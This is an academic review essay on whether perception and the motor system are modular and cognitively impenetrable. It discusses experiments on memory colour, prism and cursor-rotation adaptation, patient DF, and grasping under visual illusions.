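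Firestone and Scholl object that readers can look at a grey picture of a banana and see no yellow. The objection seems fair, because an effect several times larger than the smallest detectable difference ought to be visible against a grey background. Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2016) reply in *Memory colours affect colour appearance* that none of the proposed alternative explanations applies to their work. But *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, a conference abstract, calls the effect extremely controversial and says that many researchers doubt that it exists. It reports a new version of the experiment in which knowledge affects appearance when the image is ambiguous.

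People might also overcorrect. If they know that bananas are yellow, they may add a little blue to be sure that all the yellow has gone. This would explain why socks and golf balls have no effect, and Stokes and Bergeron do not include it among the alternatives they reject. But a 2008 study from the same laboratory makes it less likely. The effect was strongest for realistic images with texture and mostly absent for outlines of the same fruits. If overcorrection were the cause, outlines should produce the effect too, because people who recognise an outline as a banana also know that bananas are yellow.

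The same result is a problem for the claim that a belief causes the effect, since the belief is also the same in both cases. The effect seems to depend on how much the image resembles the bananas a person has seen. This suggests that the visual system has stored an association between a banana's appearance and yellow, in which case it is using its own database. Hansen and colleagues attribute the effect to "high-level visual memory", which leaves open whether that memory belongs to vision or to thought. Witzel and colleagues infer from memory's effect on colour perception that cognition affects it too, but that does not follow if vision has its own memory.

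Stokes and Bergeron reply that the associations vary between cultures and that people learn many facts about Smurfs along with their colour. German participants strongly associated the orange mouse from a children's television programme with its colour, but not the yellow Ferrari badge. This shows that people learn the associations, but a visual database can also store learned associations. A better test would change the belief and keep the image the same, for instance by telling people that the banana in the photograph belongs to a blue variety. If that changed how much blue they added, and the experimenters could rule out guessing, it would be strong evidence against encapsulation.

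A study of faces by Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji comes closer to such a test. In their first experiment, people saw a Black face as darker than a white face of the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two images until most people thought the faces were of the same race. People still judged the image made from the Black face darker, so differences in the images, such as shading, can produce the effect.

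Blurring does not explain the second experiment, in which Levin and Banaji used a racially ambiguous face and changed its label. People matched the face to a grey patch on a scale of 256 levels. On average, they chose a patch 0.465 levels too dark when the label was "Black" and 15.95 levels too light when it was "White". Stokes and Bergeron conclude that the label affects what people see. But the face appeared in a series with a clearly white face when it was labelled "Black" and with a clearly Black face when it was labelled "White", so contrast with the other face may account for some of the difference. Firestone and Scholl also think that participants may have guessed what the experimenters expected. The experiment is still among the best evidence for penetration, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the belief.

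### What cultural differences show

The distinction between using a belief and having a database shaped by experience also matters for the Müller-Lyer illusion. The 1966 cross-cultural study found that some adults were nearly immune to the illusion and that children were more susceptible than adults of the same society. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich use these findings to argue that years of experience change how people see the lines, and to challenge the idea that vision is innate.

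They caution, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the findings do not even show that an adult's visual system remains open to change, since the differences may arise during a critical stage of childhood. A modular system could develop in this way. Fodor counts the system for parsing sentences as a module, even though children acquire different languages depending on what they hear.

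### Influence between the senses

Fodor's strict notion of encapsulation has a separate problem, because the senses affect one another. In the double-flash illusion, people shown one flash of light while hearing two beeps report seeing two flashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply to the McGurk effect is much less plausible here, because there is no obvious candidate for a single specialised system that handles both flashes and beeps.

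Firestone and Scholl do not count such effects as penetration. The sound acts in less than a tenth of a second, whether or not the person wants it to, which suggests that the whole process takes place within perception. This protects the claim that perception is closed to belief, but not the stricter claim that each small module is closed to every other.

Burnston and Cohen, in *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, argue that the stricter claim is false even within vision. When a square moves at constant speed across black and white stripes, it seems to slow down where its front edge has little contrast with the background and speed up where the contrast is high. So motion perception uses information about contrast. They conclude that several processes produce partial models of the scene, which perception integrates as it goes along. On the view they reject, separate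 systems each extract one feature, such as colour, shape or motion, and combine their results only at the end.

They nevertheless defend modularity. They think its critics overreacted to this evidence by abandoning modules, and many of its friends by weakening the notion until it risks becoming trivial. They propose to define modular processes by their lack of isotropy, the openness to anything a person knows that Fodor found in the fixing of belief. A process that combines contrast, shape and sound can then still be modular, because it draws on a limited range of sources. This gives up strict encapsulation between small systems but keeps Fodor's contrast between perceiving and thinking. Defenders of this definition still have to say in advance what the limited range includes, as they do with the contents of a module's database.

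Firestone and Scholl argue only that what we believe or intend does not change what we see. Their arguments do not address the finding that listeners hear "wheel" or "peel" depending on how the sentence ends, which remains some of the better evidence that context can affect what people hear.

### Modules that beliefs can influence

Some philosophers have changed the theory so that it could survive a clear case of penetration. On Green's version, the "dimension restriction hypothesis", beliefs can influence perception only within strict limits. For example, a belief about bananas might shift a perceived colour a little towards yellow without making everything the person knows about bananas available to vision. This seems a reasonable response to the evidence, since the reported effects are mostly small, but its value depends on how precisely Green can state the limits.

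In Clarke's proposal about mental imagery, the influence is between modules. Recognising a banana would call up a yellow image, which would join the signal from the eyes before the colour system processes it. The person would see some yellow without the colour system using a belief. This is only a convenient description unless there is evidence that people form such an image and that the effect disappears when they can't.

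Ned Block distinguishes perception from thought by the format of their representations. On his view, perceptual representations are iconic, which means roughly that they represent as pictures do, and they contain no concepts. Thoughts are built from concepts and have a structure more like that of sentences. A belief could therefore influence perception without turning it into thought, just as a written description can guide a painter without turning the painting into text. Block thinks there is a good deal of truth in modularity, but his distinction does not depend on it. It also differs from Fodor's, since Fodor allowed the output of a visual module to include the concept "dog".

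### Would perception take too long without encapsulation?

If perception would be too slow without encapsulation, it must be encapsulated, whatever the experiments seem to show. Green and Clarke both try to accommodate this argument. Green limits the flow of information from thought to perception, and Clarke keeps beliefs out of the database that perception draws on.

Brooke-Wilson denies that encapsulation is necessary or sufficient for this. A visual system with access to every belief might consult only a few that the scene brings to mind, so encapsulation isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because even a small store of information can create an enormous task. For instance, a system that knew of only 30 features, each present or absent, would have to go through more than a billion combinations if it compared them all.

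The speed of vision is evidence about how much information it uses on each occasion, so it doesn't support the argument's conclusion about what information vision could use. But if modules need not be encapsulated, some processes that everyone regards as thinking might also count as modular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. That would be a problem for anyone who wants modularity to mark the border between perception and thought.

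### A dilemma for modules

Stokes and Bergeron argue that modularity fails with or without encapsulation. If modules must be encapsulated, the experiments on colour and faces show that vision is not modular. A defender can limit the claim to smaller components, such as groups of cells in the primary visual cortex, which probably are encapsulated. But few people ever doubted that, and the narrower claim loses one of the theory's main attractions. Fodor wanted people to be able to perceive how things are regardless of what they expect, and an encapsulated early stage does not guarantee this if beliefs can alter the final experience.

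This half of the dilemma is only as strong as the experiments. Defenders of modularity can keep their view if the grey banana looks yellow because of an association stored within vision. But if a belief makes it look yellow, they have a serious problem, because colour perception is one of Fodor's own examples of a module.

Theorists who drop encapsulation still have to explain double dissociations, which are one of the main reasons for believing in modules. In a double dissociation, one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. For example, some people with brain damage can't recognise faces but can recognise objects, while others have the opposite problem. The usual explanation is that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate systems, and that each patient has damage to a different one.

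But if the systems for recognising faces and objects regularly use information from other systems, a patient might lose the ability to recognise faces because one of those other systems, or its connection to face recognition, is damaged. Even a single system for recognising both faces and objects could produce the double dissociation if it needed one outside source for faces and another for objects. The double dissociation would then no longer be good evidence for two modules.

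The argument works well against modules that can use almost any outside information, but it has less force against Green's kind, which can use only a little. Encapsulated modules have a milder form of the same problem, because they also need incoming signals, and damage to those connections could remove an ability while leaving the module intact. A double dissociation is therefore better evidence about a system itself when that system relies on fewer outside sources.

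## Is the motor system a module?

Few philosophers have asked whether the motor system is a module, perhaps because thought seems to influence it, as when a person reaches for a glass because she wants a drink. In *The Modularity of the Motor System* (2021), Mylopoulos argues that the motor system is a module in a broadly Fodorian sense. On her view, it takes instructions from thought but can't consult the person's beliefs while it carries them out.

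Mylopoulos accepts that the motor system is cognitively penetrable, since intentions affect it in a way that makes sense given their content. In reasoning, the relevant relation is usually inference, but in action, she says, it is the relation of means to end. Reaching out makes sense given the intention to drink, because it is a way of getting hold of the glass. Every successful intentional action involves this relation. Penetration of this kind doesn't raise the worry about penetrable perception, which is that a belief might corrupt the evidence for itself. On the standard view, beliefs and desires make a movement rational by causing it.

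So her evidence has to come from cases where a person has a relevant belief, intends to act on it, and has time to do so, but still moves as if they didn't have it. Such cases would be the motor counterpart of the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### Movements that knowledge does not correct

Mylopoulos sets aside very fast movements, although they seem promising as evidence that the motor system is a module. Pisella, Gréa and colleagues (2000), in *An ‘automatic pilot’ for the hand in human posterior parietal cortex*, asked people to point at a target that sometimes jumped left or right as they began to move. They told one group to follow the target when it jumped and another to stop. Some people in the second group followed it anyway, and were frustrated when they realised what they had done.

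According to Mylopoulos, people failed to stop only in movements that lasted less than 300 milliseconds. An intention to stop takes time to form and reach the hand, so the failures may reflect a delay rather than a limit on what information the motor system can use. The experimenters also found that people did not make these involuntary corrections when a change of colour, instead of a jump, signalled the new target. This suggests a limit on the visual information that fast corrections use, but it is not evidence about whether beliefs can influence them.

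Experiments with prism goggles avoid the problem of delay. If the goggles shift everything a person sees to the right, the balls she throws at a target land too far to the right. Over 10 to 15 throws, she gradually corrects her aim. When she takes the goggles off, her throws land too far to the left until she has practiced more, even though she knows the goggles are off, sees the target where it is, and can take as long as she likes over each throw. Mylopoulos cites a 1996 study by Martin and colleagues in which people at first showed these after-effects even when they deliberately tried to compensate.

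Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, ran three experiments with 47 people and found that under mirror-reversed feedback, the automatic adjustment of movements made errors larger. As Mylopoulos describes the procedure, participants reached for targets without seeing their hand, while a cursor on a screen moved as the hand's mirror image. Some targets lay on the mirror line itself, where a straight reach takes both the hand and the cursor to the target. The experimenters told participants to ignore the cursor and move the hand to the target, but their reaches drifted further from the target over successive trials.

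The reaches drifted because each correction increased the error. If the hand strays two degrees clockwise, the cursor strays two degrees anticlockwise, and the usual correction is to aim the next reach further clockwise. This takes both the hand and the cursor further off. Another group had to bring the cursor through the target and could use any strategy they liked, but their reaches also drifted.

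The drift seems to come from the automatic process itself, not from a conflict between that process and the strategy. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system* reports an attempt to isolate the automatic process, which still adjusted movements in the wrong direction, as if the display were rotated rather than mirrored. However, participants who were free to use a strategy did not necessarily have the right one, and these results would be better evidence for encapsulation if participants had known exactly what correction to make.

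People can learn to move accurately when a mirror reverses what they see, but mostly by thinking about it. H.M., a patient who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery, improved at mirror drawing from one day to the next. Many psychologists took this to show that motor skill is separate from conscious thought. Tsay and colleagues (2024) point out that H.M. may have used conscious strategies within each session and then forgotten them. They cite evidence that such strategies are the main source of improvement in mirror drawing. In *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation*, 42 of 50 people learned a mirror reversal when feedback about their errors was direct, but only 33 of 71 did when it was indirect.

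The automatic process may be able to change, though. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* describes people suppressing it in a mirror task, some much more than others. One explanation the paper considers is that mirror errors keep changing direction, and a history of inconsistent errors weakens the response to them. A module could change in this way because it would be learning from its own record of errors, not from the person's belief that she is looking at a mirror.

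### Hitting one target by aiming at another

In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), Mazzoni and Krakauer asked participants to move the wrist to send a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart on a circle. After some normal trials, the experimenters rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees anticlockwise, and participants missed twice, each time by about 45 degrees. The experimenters then explained the rotation and told participants to cancel it by aiming at the next target clockwise, which would send the cursor to the correct one.

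This immediately cut errors almost to zero. But as participants continued, the cursor drifted away from the proper target and towards the one they were aiming at. They noticed they were getting worse and found it frustrating, but could not say what was going wrong.

Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift by supposing that the motor system predicts where each movement will take the cursor and adjusts later movements when the prediction fails. If a participant aims at the neighbouring target, the system predicts that the cursor will go there. It goes to the proper target instead. The participant has succeeded, but there is a 45-degree gap between prediction and result, so the system shifts the next movement further clockwise, which pulls the cursor off the proper target. (Hadjiosif and colleagues, who include Krakauer, now doubt that predictions drive this kind of learning, and think errors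 adjust the movement directly. On either account, the adjustment ignores what the participant knows about the rotation.)

When the experimenters switched off the rotation and said so, participants still missed by an average of 14.4 degrees. A second group, who had faced the rotation without a strategy, missed by 16.5 degrees, which was not significantly different. A habit of aiming to one side can't explain these misses, because when participants aimed at the neighbouring target without any rotation, they could return to normal aiming within one movement.

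The strategy may have affected what the motor system learned. The two groups adapted at a similar rate over the first 24 movements, but by the end the group with the strategy had learned 42 per cent of the rotation and the other group 70 per cent. Mazzoni and Krakauer suggest that participants who saw their accuracy getting worse began to try other strategies. If so, thought changed where they aimed but not the process of adaptation. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that thought influenced adaptation more directly.

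Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, ran the task for 320 trials, nearly four times as many. They also varied whether participants could see the neighbouring targets, which served as landmarks to aim at. Each group had ten people.

| Landmarks | Largest drift | After-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8° | 19.2° |
| Vanished when the hand moved | 10.0° | 10.4° |
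| Never visible | 3.2° | 6.8° |

People who could always see the landmarks drifted the most, but they eventually recovered, and by the end they missed by only 0.3 degrees on average. When the rotation stopped and they aimed straight at the target, they missed by 19.2 degrees, more than they had ever drifted. This after-effect suggests that their knowledge still had not reached the motor system. The adaptation had continued, and they had compensated for it by changing their aim.

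Taylor and Ivry's model separates two kinds of error. The aiming error is the gap between where the person aims and where the cursor goes, and it drives the automatic process. The target error is the gap between the target and the cursor, and it leads the person to change her strategy. In its simplest form, the automatic part of the model is:

new estimate of the rotation = A × old estimate + B × aiming error

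When Taylor and Ivry fitted the model to their results, A was about 0.99 and B about 0.012. So almost all of what the system has learned carries over to the next trial, and an aiming error of 45 degrees changes the estimate by only about half a degree. If the system forgot nothing (A = 1) and people never changed their aim, the drift would continue to the full 45 degrees, but nobody drifted that far.

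Mylopoulos has changed her view of whether the motor system is modular. In her earlier post on the iCog blog, she took the eventual recovery to show that people can, through their own efforts, make the motor system more sensitive to their intentions. In a conference abstract also called *The Modularity of the Motor System* (2019), she concluded that the system is "quasi-modular, at best", because it is only partly encapsulated and the agent can strategically alter how encapsulated it is. By 2021 she was calling it modular without the qualification. The size of the after-effect favours the later view, since the participants' efforts seem to have changed the instructions the system received, while the system went on adapting as before.

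Later researchers have found that people who rely more on strategy tend to show less automatic adaptation. If missing the target also helps to drive adaptation, a strategy that prevents misses removes some of the feedback the system would have learned from. Thought would then influence adaptation by changing this feedback, much as closing one's eyes influences vision, rather than by interfering with the process itself. *Training Context Determines Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Motor Adaptation*, a conference abstract, reports that two groups who trained differently can compensate equally well and still differ in their after-effects. Good performance alone is therefore weak evidence about whether strategy or adaptation produced it.

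### From an intention to a muscle command

Mylopoulos still has to explain how an intention can guide a system that has no access to beliefs. She develops a model by Elisabeth Pacherie in which goals form a hierarchy, and each level specifies a means to the goal above it. In her example, she is playing darts in a bar and has had a beer. She knows that her throws go slightly to the right after a beer, so she decides to aim further left on her next turn.

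This decision produces a distal intention, an intention for the future. When her turn comes, she forms a proximal intention, to throw now. This proximal intention contains what Mylopoulos calls an executable action concept, which a person can acquire only by performing the action. Someone who has watched a lot of gymnastics may have a concept of a cartwheel that lets her recognise one, but she lacks the executable concept if she can't do a cartwheel herself.

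An executable concept is linked to a motor schema, a stored representation of the general form of an action. The schema for throwing a dart specifies that the arm swings back, accelerates forward and releases the dart, but it leaves open such things as the force, speed and direction of the throw. Visual information about the board and stored records of which settings have led to which results help to determine these, producing detailed motor commands.

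Mylopoulos tentatively suggests that the concept works as a pointer, an idea she takes from Quilty-Dunn. A pointer gives the address of stored information without containing it. People can think that most dogs are friendly without going through everything they know about dogs, and they can likewise intend to throw a dart without thinking about how their elbow will move.

On this model, an intention influences movement by selecting a schema and directing attention. If someone intends to take the milk out of the fridge, she attends to the carton, and the motor system receives information about its position, shape and size, but not her belief that the milk is about to go off. When she aims left at the dartboard, the motor system receives only the throw she has decided on and the place she is looking at, not her reasons for aiming there.

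The model also accounts for the after-effects. Using the goggles or the rotated cursor changes the stored records of which settings lead to which results. These records are wrong when conditions return to normal. The system has to correct them through practice because it can't look up the belief that conditions have changed. The model is compatible with encapsulation but doesn't show that the system is encapsulated, since a similar hierarchy could exist in a system that looked up beliefs when needed. The case for encapsulation therefore rests on the experiments.

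Mylopoulos claims only that the motor system is encapsulated from central cognition. She calls this weak encapsulation, and says she doesn't know whether any system is strongly encapsulated, that is, closed to every other system. She does not claim that the motor system is closed to perception, and her evidence suggests that it isn't, since adaptation is a response to what people see, and Taylor and Ivry could reduce the drift by removing landmarks from the screen. Her argument therefore supports the claim that the motor system is encapsulated from belief, but not the claim that perception and the motor system are encapsulated from each other.

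### Does an intention count as an input?

In 2013 the philosopher Wayne Wu gave an argument that would rule out even weak encapsulation. Intentions are stored plans that belong to the system for practical reasoning. The motor system's computations depend on what the person intends, and therefore on information stored in another system, so the motor system is not encapsulated.

Mylopoulos replies that Wu conflates receiving an intention as input with having access to the store of intentions and beliefs while working. A system that only receives the intention can still be sensitive to its content. By Wu's reasoning, hardly any system would be encapsulated. The sentence parser's results depend on input from the ears, for example, and nobody thinks that this alone makes the parser unencapsulated.

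Philip Robbins and Zoe Drayson, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry in 2025, accept the distinction between inputs and information consulted during processing, but use it against Mylopoulos. They argue that if intentions are merely inputs, the motor system is cognitively penetrable only in a trivial sense. This seems right, but it barely weakens the case for modularity. It means Mylopoulos could have defended the simpler view that the motor system is encapsulated from beliefs and not penetrable in any interesting sense.

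Their more important objection is that an encapsulated system may use only its inputs and its own database, whereas the motor system Mylopoulos describes also uses sensory information selected by attention. She could call this information a further input, but a person's hand adjusts to what they see throughout a reach, and information that a system looks up as it works does not count as input.

If her model is correct, Robbins and Drayson are therefore right that the motor system isn't encapsulated in Fodor's strict sense. But she claimed only that it is closed to central cognition, and the objection doesn't refute that claim. Her view resembles Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation, which allows a system to use some outside information, but hers is more informative because it specifies which information the system can't use.

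Defenders of encapsulation may still end up counting anything that thought contributes to a movement as "input". Suppose a person reaching for a cup remembers halfway through that it is hot and slows down. A defender can say that she formed a new intention, which the motor system received as a new input. If defenders can say this about every case, no observation could count against encapsulation.

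The rotation experiment shows how to avoid this. Participants intended to aim at the neighbouring target because they believed the cursor would turn 45 degrees. The intention affected their movements immediately. The belief was just as relevant, because anyone who considered it would expect the cursor to miss the place she aimed at and would see no error to correct. Yet the adaptation went ahead as if they had no such belief. So the distinction between receiving an intention and consulting beliefs has observable consequences, at least in this case.

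The result may not extend to everything the motor system does. These experiments concern adaptation, and they don't show that choosing a grip or setting the force of a lift is equally closed to belief. Someone who learns that a suitcase is empty will usually lift it with less force. The belief may first change her intention, so that she means to lift gently, or the system that sets the force may use the belief directly. Experiments on whether knowledge about an object affects how the hand approaches it would help to decide between these explanations.

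### How a thought can guide a movement

Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia argued in 2014 that it is puzzling how the motor system can use intentions. They hold that intentions have a propositional format, meaning roughly that they are built like sentences, while motor representations have a different format. Both can represent the same outcome, such as grasping a cup, but on their view no single planning process can use both, and nothing translates one into the other. The interface problem is to explain how the two still match, so that a person who intends to grasp the cup doesn't push it away.

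The problem bears directly on modularity because a difference in format is one possible answer to Butterfill's earlier question of what makes a module encapsulated. If the motor system can't process anything sentence-like, it can't use beliefs, but then it shouldn't be able to use intentions either. A good solution has to explain how the motor system can use intentions and, if Mylopoulos is right, why it can't use most beliefs.

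Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, reviews the main proposals for how intentions connect to motor representations. Sinigaglia and Butterfill suggest that a person links the two by imagining herself performing the action. Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that this implicitly relies on translation, and that people are not normally thought to be aware of their motor representations. They propose learned associations instead, a role played by executable action concepts in Mylopoulos's model. Joshua Shepherd holds that an intention can have two formats at once, one for reasoning and one for guiding movement. Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani go further, holding that intentions and motor representations share a format.

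Associations fit encapsulation best. If only action concepts have links to motor schemas, then an intention to throw can reach the motor system but a belief about a rotated cursor can't. But people can also carry out intentions they have never had before. For example, a darts player can decide to throw slightly more softly than usual. Attention might explain how she aims at a new place, since she can look at it, but she can't look at a degree of softness. Unless she already has an association for exactly that throw, something has to turn "slightly more softly" into a setting for force, which sounds like translation.

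Christensen thinks associations are part of the answer but are too limited to be all of it. He argues that the problem depends on a mistaken picture in which thought chooses the goal and the motor system does the rest by itself. Even on that picture, thought takes over some of the control of movement when people are learning a skill or when conditions are unusual. A learner driver, for example, has to think about when to press the clutch. Motor control researchers have also generally assumed that the brain translates goals into motor terms. In his view, the brain contains rules for building and linking systems of representation, and it uses these rules to construct the interface during development and as people acquire skills.

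Shepherd also accepts translation, and Christensen objects that this makes Shepherd's proposal partly unnecessary. If the brain can translate an intention into motor terms, the intention doesn't need to be in a motor format already. Christensen makes the same objection to Ferretti and Caiani.

A defender of modularity could accept much of Christensen's account by saying that a learner's thoughts give the motor system more detailed instructions. Christensen rejects this reply, arguing that the normal function of some cognitive representations is to control movement. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a motor representation. If any representation whose role is to specify movement counts, then the learner's thought about the clutch is a motor representation, and the motor system extends into conscious thought. The thought remains outside the motor system if motor representations must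 belong to a separate system.

Translation also makes encapsulation harder to explain. If the brain can translate "slightly more softly" into motor terms, a difference in format doesn't fully explain why the motor system can't use the belief that "the cursor turns 45 degrees". Mylopoulos would need another explanation. Perhaps, in line with Christensen's idea that people build the interface as they learn, its links develop only where people have needed them. People often have to throw more softly, but before they enter the laboratory they have hardly ever had to override what they see when controlling a movement.

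## Does vision for action work apart from conscious vision?

Melvyn Goodale and David Milner, who study vision and the brain, have argued for the two visual systems hypothesis since 1992. When a person reaches for a mug, they propose, one pathway in her brain produces what she sees and recognises, while another uses light from the same mug to work out where her hand should go and how wide it should open. On this hypothesis, her impression that she guides her hand by the mug she sees is largely an illusion.

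Both pathways start from the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs to the back of the parietal lobe, near the top of the head. When Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin described these streams in monkeys in 1982, they proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. Goodale and Humphrey (1998) explain in *The objects of action and perception* that, under the newer hypothesis, both streams process an object's size, shape, orientation and location, but for different purposes. For example, it helps to ignore where one is standing when recognising a mug, but picking it up requires its current position relative to one's hand.

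### Three claims in one hypothesis

Grünbaum (2017), in *The Perception-Action Model*, divides the hypothesis into three claims. Hardly anyone disputes the anatomical claim, that there are two visual streams. The functional claim is that one mechanism works out an object's features for grasping and an independent one works them out for recognition and judgement. The third claim is that only processing in the ventral stream can produce conscious visual experience.

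He calls this functional claim the strong version. On a weaker version, the brain works out the mug's width only once, before the streams divide, and sends the result down both. Separate anatomy is compatible with both versions. Grünbaum gives the example of an ambidextrous person, whose left and right hands depend on partly separate circuits. Damage could affect one hand and spare the other, but nobody would conclude that the brain estimates the mug's width separately for each hand.

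### Patient DF

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman whom researchers call DF. The poisoning left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise things by their shape, although she could still see colours and textures. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that she can't tell a square block from a rectangular one with the same surface area.

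The best-known test used a slot that the experimenters could set at different angles. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, recalls that the angles DF reported had little or no relation to the real ones. She did no better when she tried to match the slot's angle by turning a card in her hand. But when the experimenters asked her to post the card through the slot, she did so without difficulty, turning her hand the right way from the start of the movement.

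DF's performance with blocks was similar. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, her estimates were no better than chance. When she reached out to pick the block up, her hand opened wider for wider blocks before she touched them. Whitwell and colleagues compared results from two decades of such tests. On average, her grip changed somewhat less with block width than other people's did, but her estimates of width didn't change with it at all.

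DF's ability to grasp an object depends on the object being there. If healthy people see a block that is then taken away, they can show how they would have picked it up, and their grip still matches its width after 30 seconds. DF can't do this after two seconds. Her memory isn't the problem, since she opens her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. The likely explanation is that healthy people use a memory of what they saw, and DF never saw the block's shape.

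In 2012 Himmelbach and colleagues compared DF's earlier results with those of 20 new control participants. She was slightly worse than the controls at posting the card, and she chose less suitable places to grip pebble-shaped objects. But her judgements of shape were far worse than her movements, so there is still a contrast between the two, though it is one of degree.

In the same year, Thomas Schenk proposed that DF makes up for her poor vision with touch. He used a mirror to show her blocks that were not where they appeared to be, so her fingers closed on empty air, and her grip no longer matched the blocks' widths. Whitwell and colleagues report a version in which her fingers always met a real block whose width never changed. She could then learn nothing by touch about the width of the block she was looking at, yet her grip matched it again. Handling each block after estimating its width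 didn't improve her estimates. These results make Schenk's explanation unlikely, although they also suggest that normal grasping requires the hand to touch something at the end.

DF's case is good evidence that people can grasp simple objects without being able to report their shape, but weaker evidence that the brain works out shape twice. On the weak version of the hypothesis, her brain could still compute a block's width once, before the streams divide, and the damage could prevent the result from being used for recognition but not for grasping.

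### The opposite deficit

People with optic ataxia, which results from damage to the back of the parietal lobe, have trouble using vision to guide their hands. One such patient, RV, could easily tell irregular flat shapes apart but often put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up, so that they slipped. Another patient, DF, had trouble telling the same kind of shapes apart but placed her fingers well when she picked them up. The two patients seem to form a double dissociation between seeing shape and using it to guide the hand.

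However, the two conditions overlap. Optic ataxia mostly affects reaching for things at the edge of vision. Karnath and Perenin studied 16 patients who all misreached for targets there, on the side opposite their brain damage. The damage that set them apart from other parietal patients was greatest in two neighbouring areas, including the parieto-occipital cortex, which is also damaged in DF. She too points badly at targets at the edge of her vision, though not at targets in front of her. So DF's damage is not confined to the ventral stream, and her contrast with optic ataxia holds only for objects near the centre of vision.

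The hypothesis has relied heavily on evidence from this one woman. Hesse, Ball and Schenk, in *Pointing in Visual Periphery* (2014), count more than 45 published studies of her. Whitwell and colleagues cite a second patient, JS, who has damage to a different part of the ventral stream and shows a similar contrast between perceiving shape and grasping.

### Does the hand resist illusions?

If healthy people also have two visual systems, an illusion might affect one and not the other. In the Ebbinghaus (or Titchener) illusion, a disc looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles do. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale built a version with thin solid discs in 1995. According to Briscoe's *Do intentions for action penetrate visual experience?* (2014), people had to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right disc if they looked different. Their choice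 showed how they saw the discs, and the widest opening of their hand as they reached showed what size they were preparing to grasp. The illusion affected the hand's opening less than it affected their judgement.

The illusion did affect grip in the 1995 experiment, though many writers took the result to mean that the hand is immune. According to *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions*, the effect on grip was about 65 per cent of the effect on judgement. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, list six studies in which the illusion changed people's grip by between 0.95 and 1.6 millimetres. The largest change was in the 1995 experiment.

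The remaining difference may come from how the experimenters measured judgement. People judged the two discs by comparing them with each other, but they grasped only one. Comparing the discs directly makes the illusion about 50 per cent stronger than comparing each with a neutral disc and adding up the effects. If that increase applied here, comparing each with a neutral disc would have given about two-thirds of the reported effect on judgement, almost exactly the effect the experiment found for grip. In *Grasping Visual Illusions* (2000), Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues found no evidence that the illusion affects perception and action differently.

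Some experiments have a further problem, because they ask people to show a disc's size with finger and thumb, and people exaggerate. In one study from 1998, making the disc 1 millimetre larger increased these estimates by about 1.6 millimetres. An illusion that made a disc look 1 millimetre larger should therefore also add 1.6 millimetres to the estimate. To compare measures fairly, one has to correct for this:

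corrected effect = measured effect ÷ change in response per millimetre of real size

The divisor for grip is about 0.82. An effect of 1.6 millimetres on manual estimates and one of 0.82 millimetres on grip are therefore both about 1 millimetre after correction, although the first is about twice as large before it.

Defenders of the hypothesis explained the effect on grip differently. Angela Haffenden and Goodale suggested that people reach as if the surrounding circles were obstacles. In the usual display, the small circles are so close to the disc that people open their hand wide enough to clear the whole ring, while the large circles leave a gap that the fingers fit into. Grip size would then appear to match the illusion even though people were only avoiding the circles.

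Kopiske and colleagues tested this with 144 people in four laboratories, using methods that reviewers had approved in advance. They varied the size of the circles separately from their distance to the disc. If people were avoiding obstacles, they should open their hand wider for large circles close to the disc than for small circles further away. Instead, they opened it wider for the small, more distant circles, as the illusion predicts. After correction, the effect on grip was about as large as the effect on judgement. The researchers also found pairs of discs that looked equal to each participant but differed in real size, and people's grip followed the apparent size.

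Some defenders remain unconvinced. Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, tracked people's eyes and hands to test whether the hand resists the illusion only because people look at the disc and ignore the circles. They concluded that this doesn't explain the difference between grasping and judging. But Franz offers a different explanation, that people compare two discs when judging and grasp only one. For this illusion, the evidence now seems to favour the critics.

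The hand may still resist other illusions. A hollow mask can look like a normal, protruding face. In 2006 Króliczak and colleagues stuck a small magnet on such a mask and asked people either to mark where it was or to flick it off. People marked the magnet's apparent position but flicked at its real one. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* reports that grasping with two hands resists the Wundt–Jastrow illusion, in which one of two identical curved shapes looks longer. But Zhao's *Acting on What You are Perceiving* cites an experiment in which people threw a beanbag to the end of a Müller-Lyer line. The illusion affected their throws as much as their spoken estimates of distance.

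A similar dispute concerns Weber's law, the principle that the smallest difference in size people can detect grows in proportion to the size. Several studies reported that judgements of size follow the law but grasping doesn't. *Modal and amodal cognition* cites a later review by Bhatia and colleagues, who found that grasping follows it too after correcting for problems with the methods.

### Two representations or two systems?

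Much of the recent philosophical debate is about what such experiments could show even if they worked perfectly. Henke (2024), in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, which appeared in a 2025 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, argues that they strongly support two representations but only moderately support two systems. If a person's judgement reflects one size and her grip another in the same circumstances, her brain must represent two sizes, but a single system could produce both. Henke's argument needs only one such difference that other laboratories can reproduce, so it could hold even if the Ebbinghaus illusion doesn't provide one.

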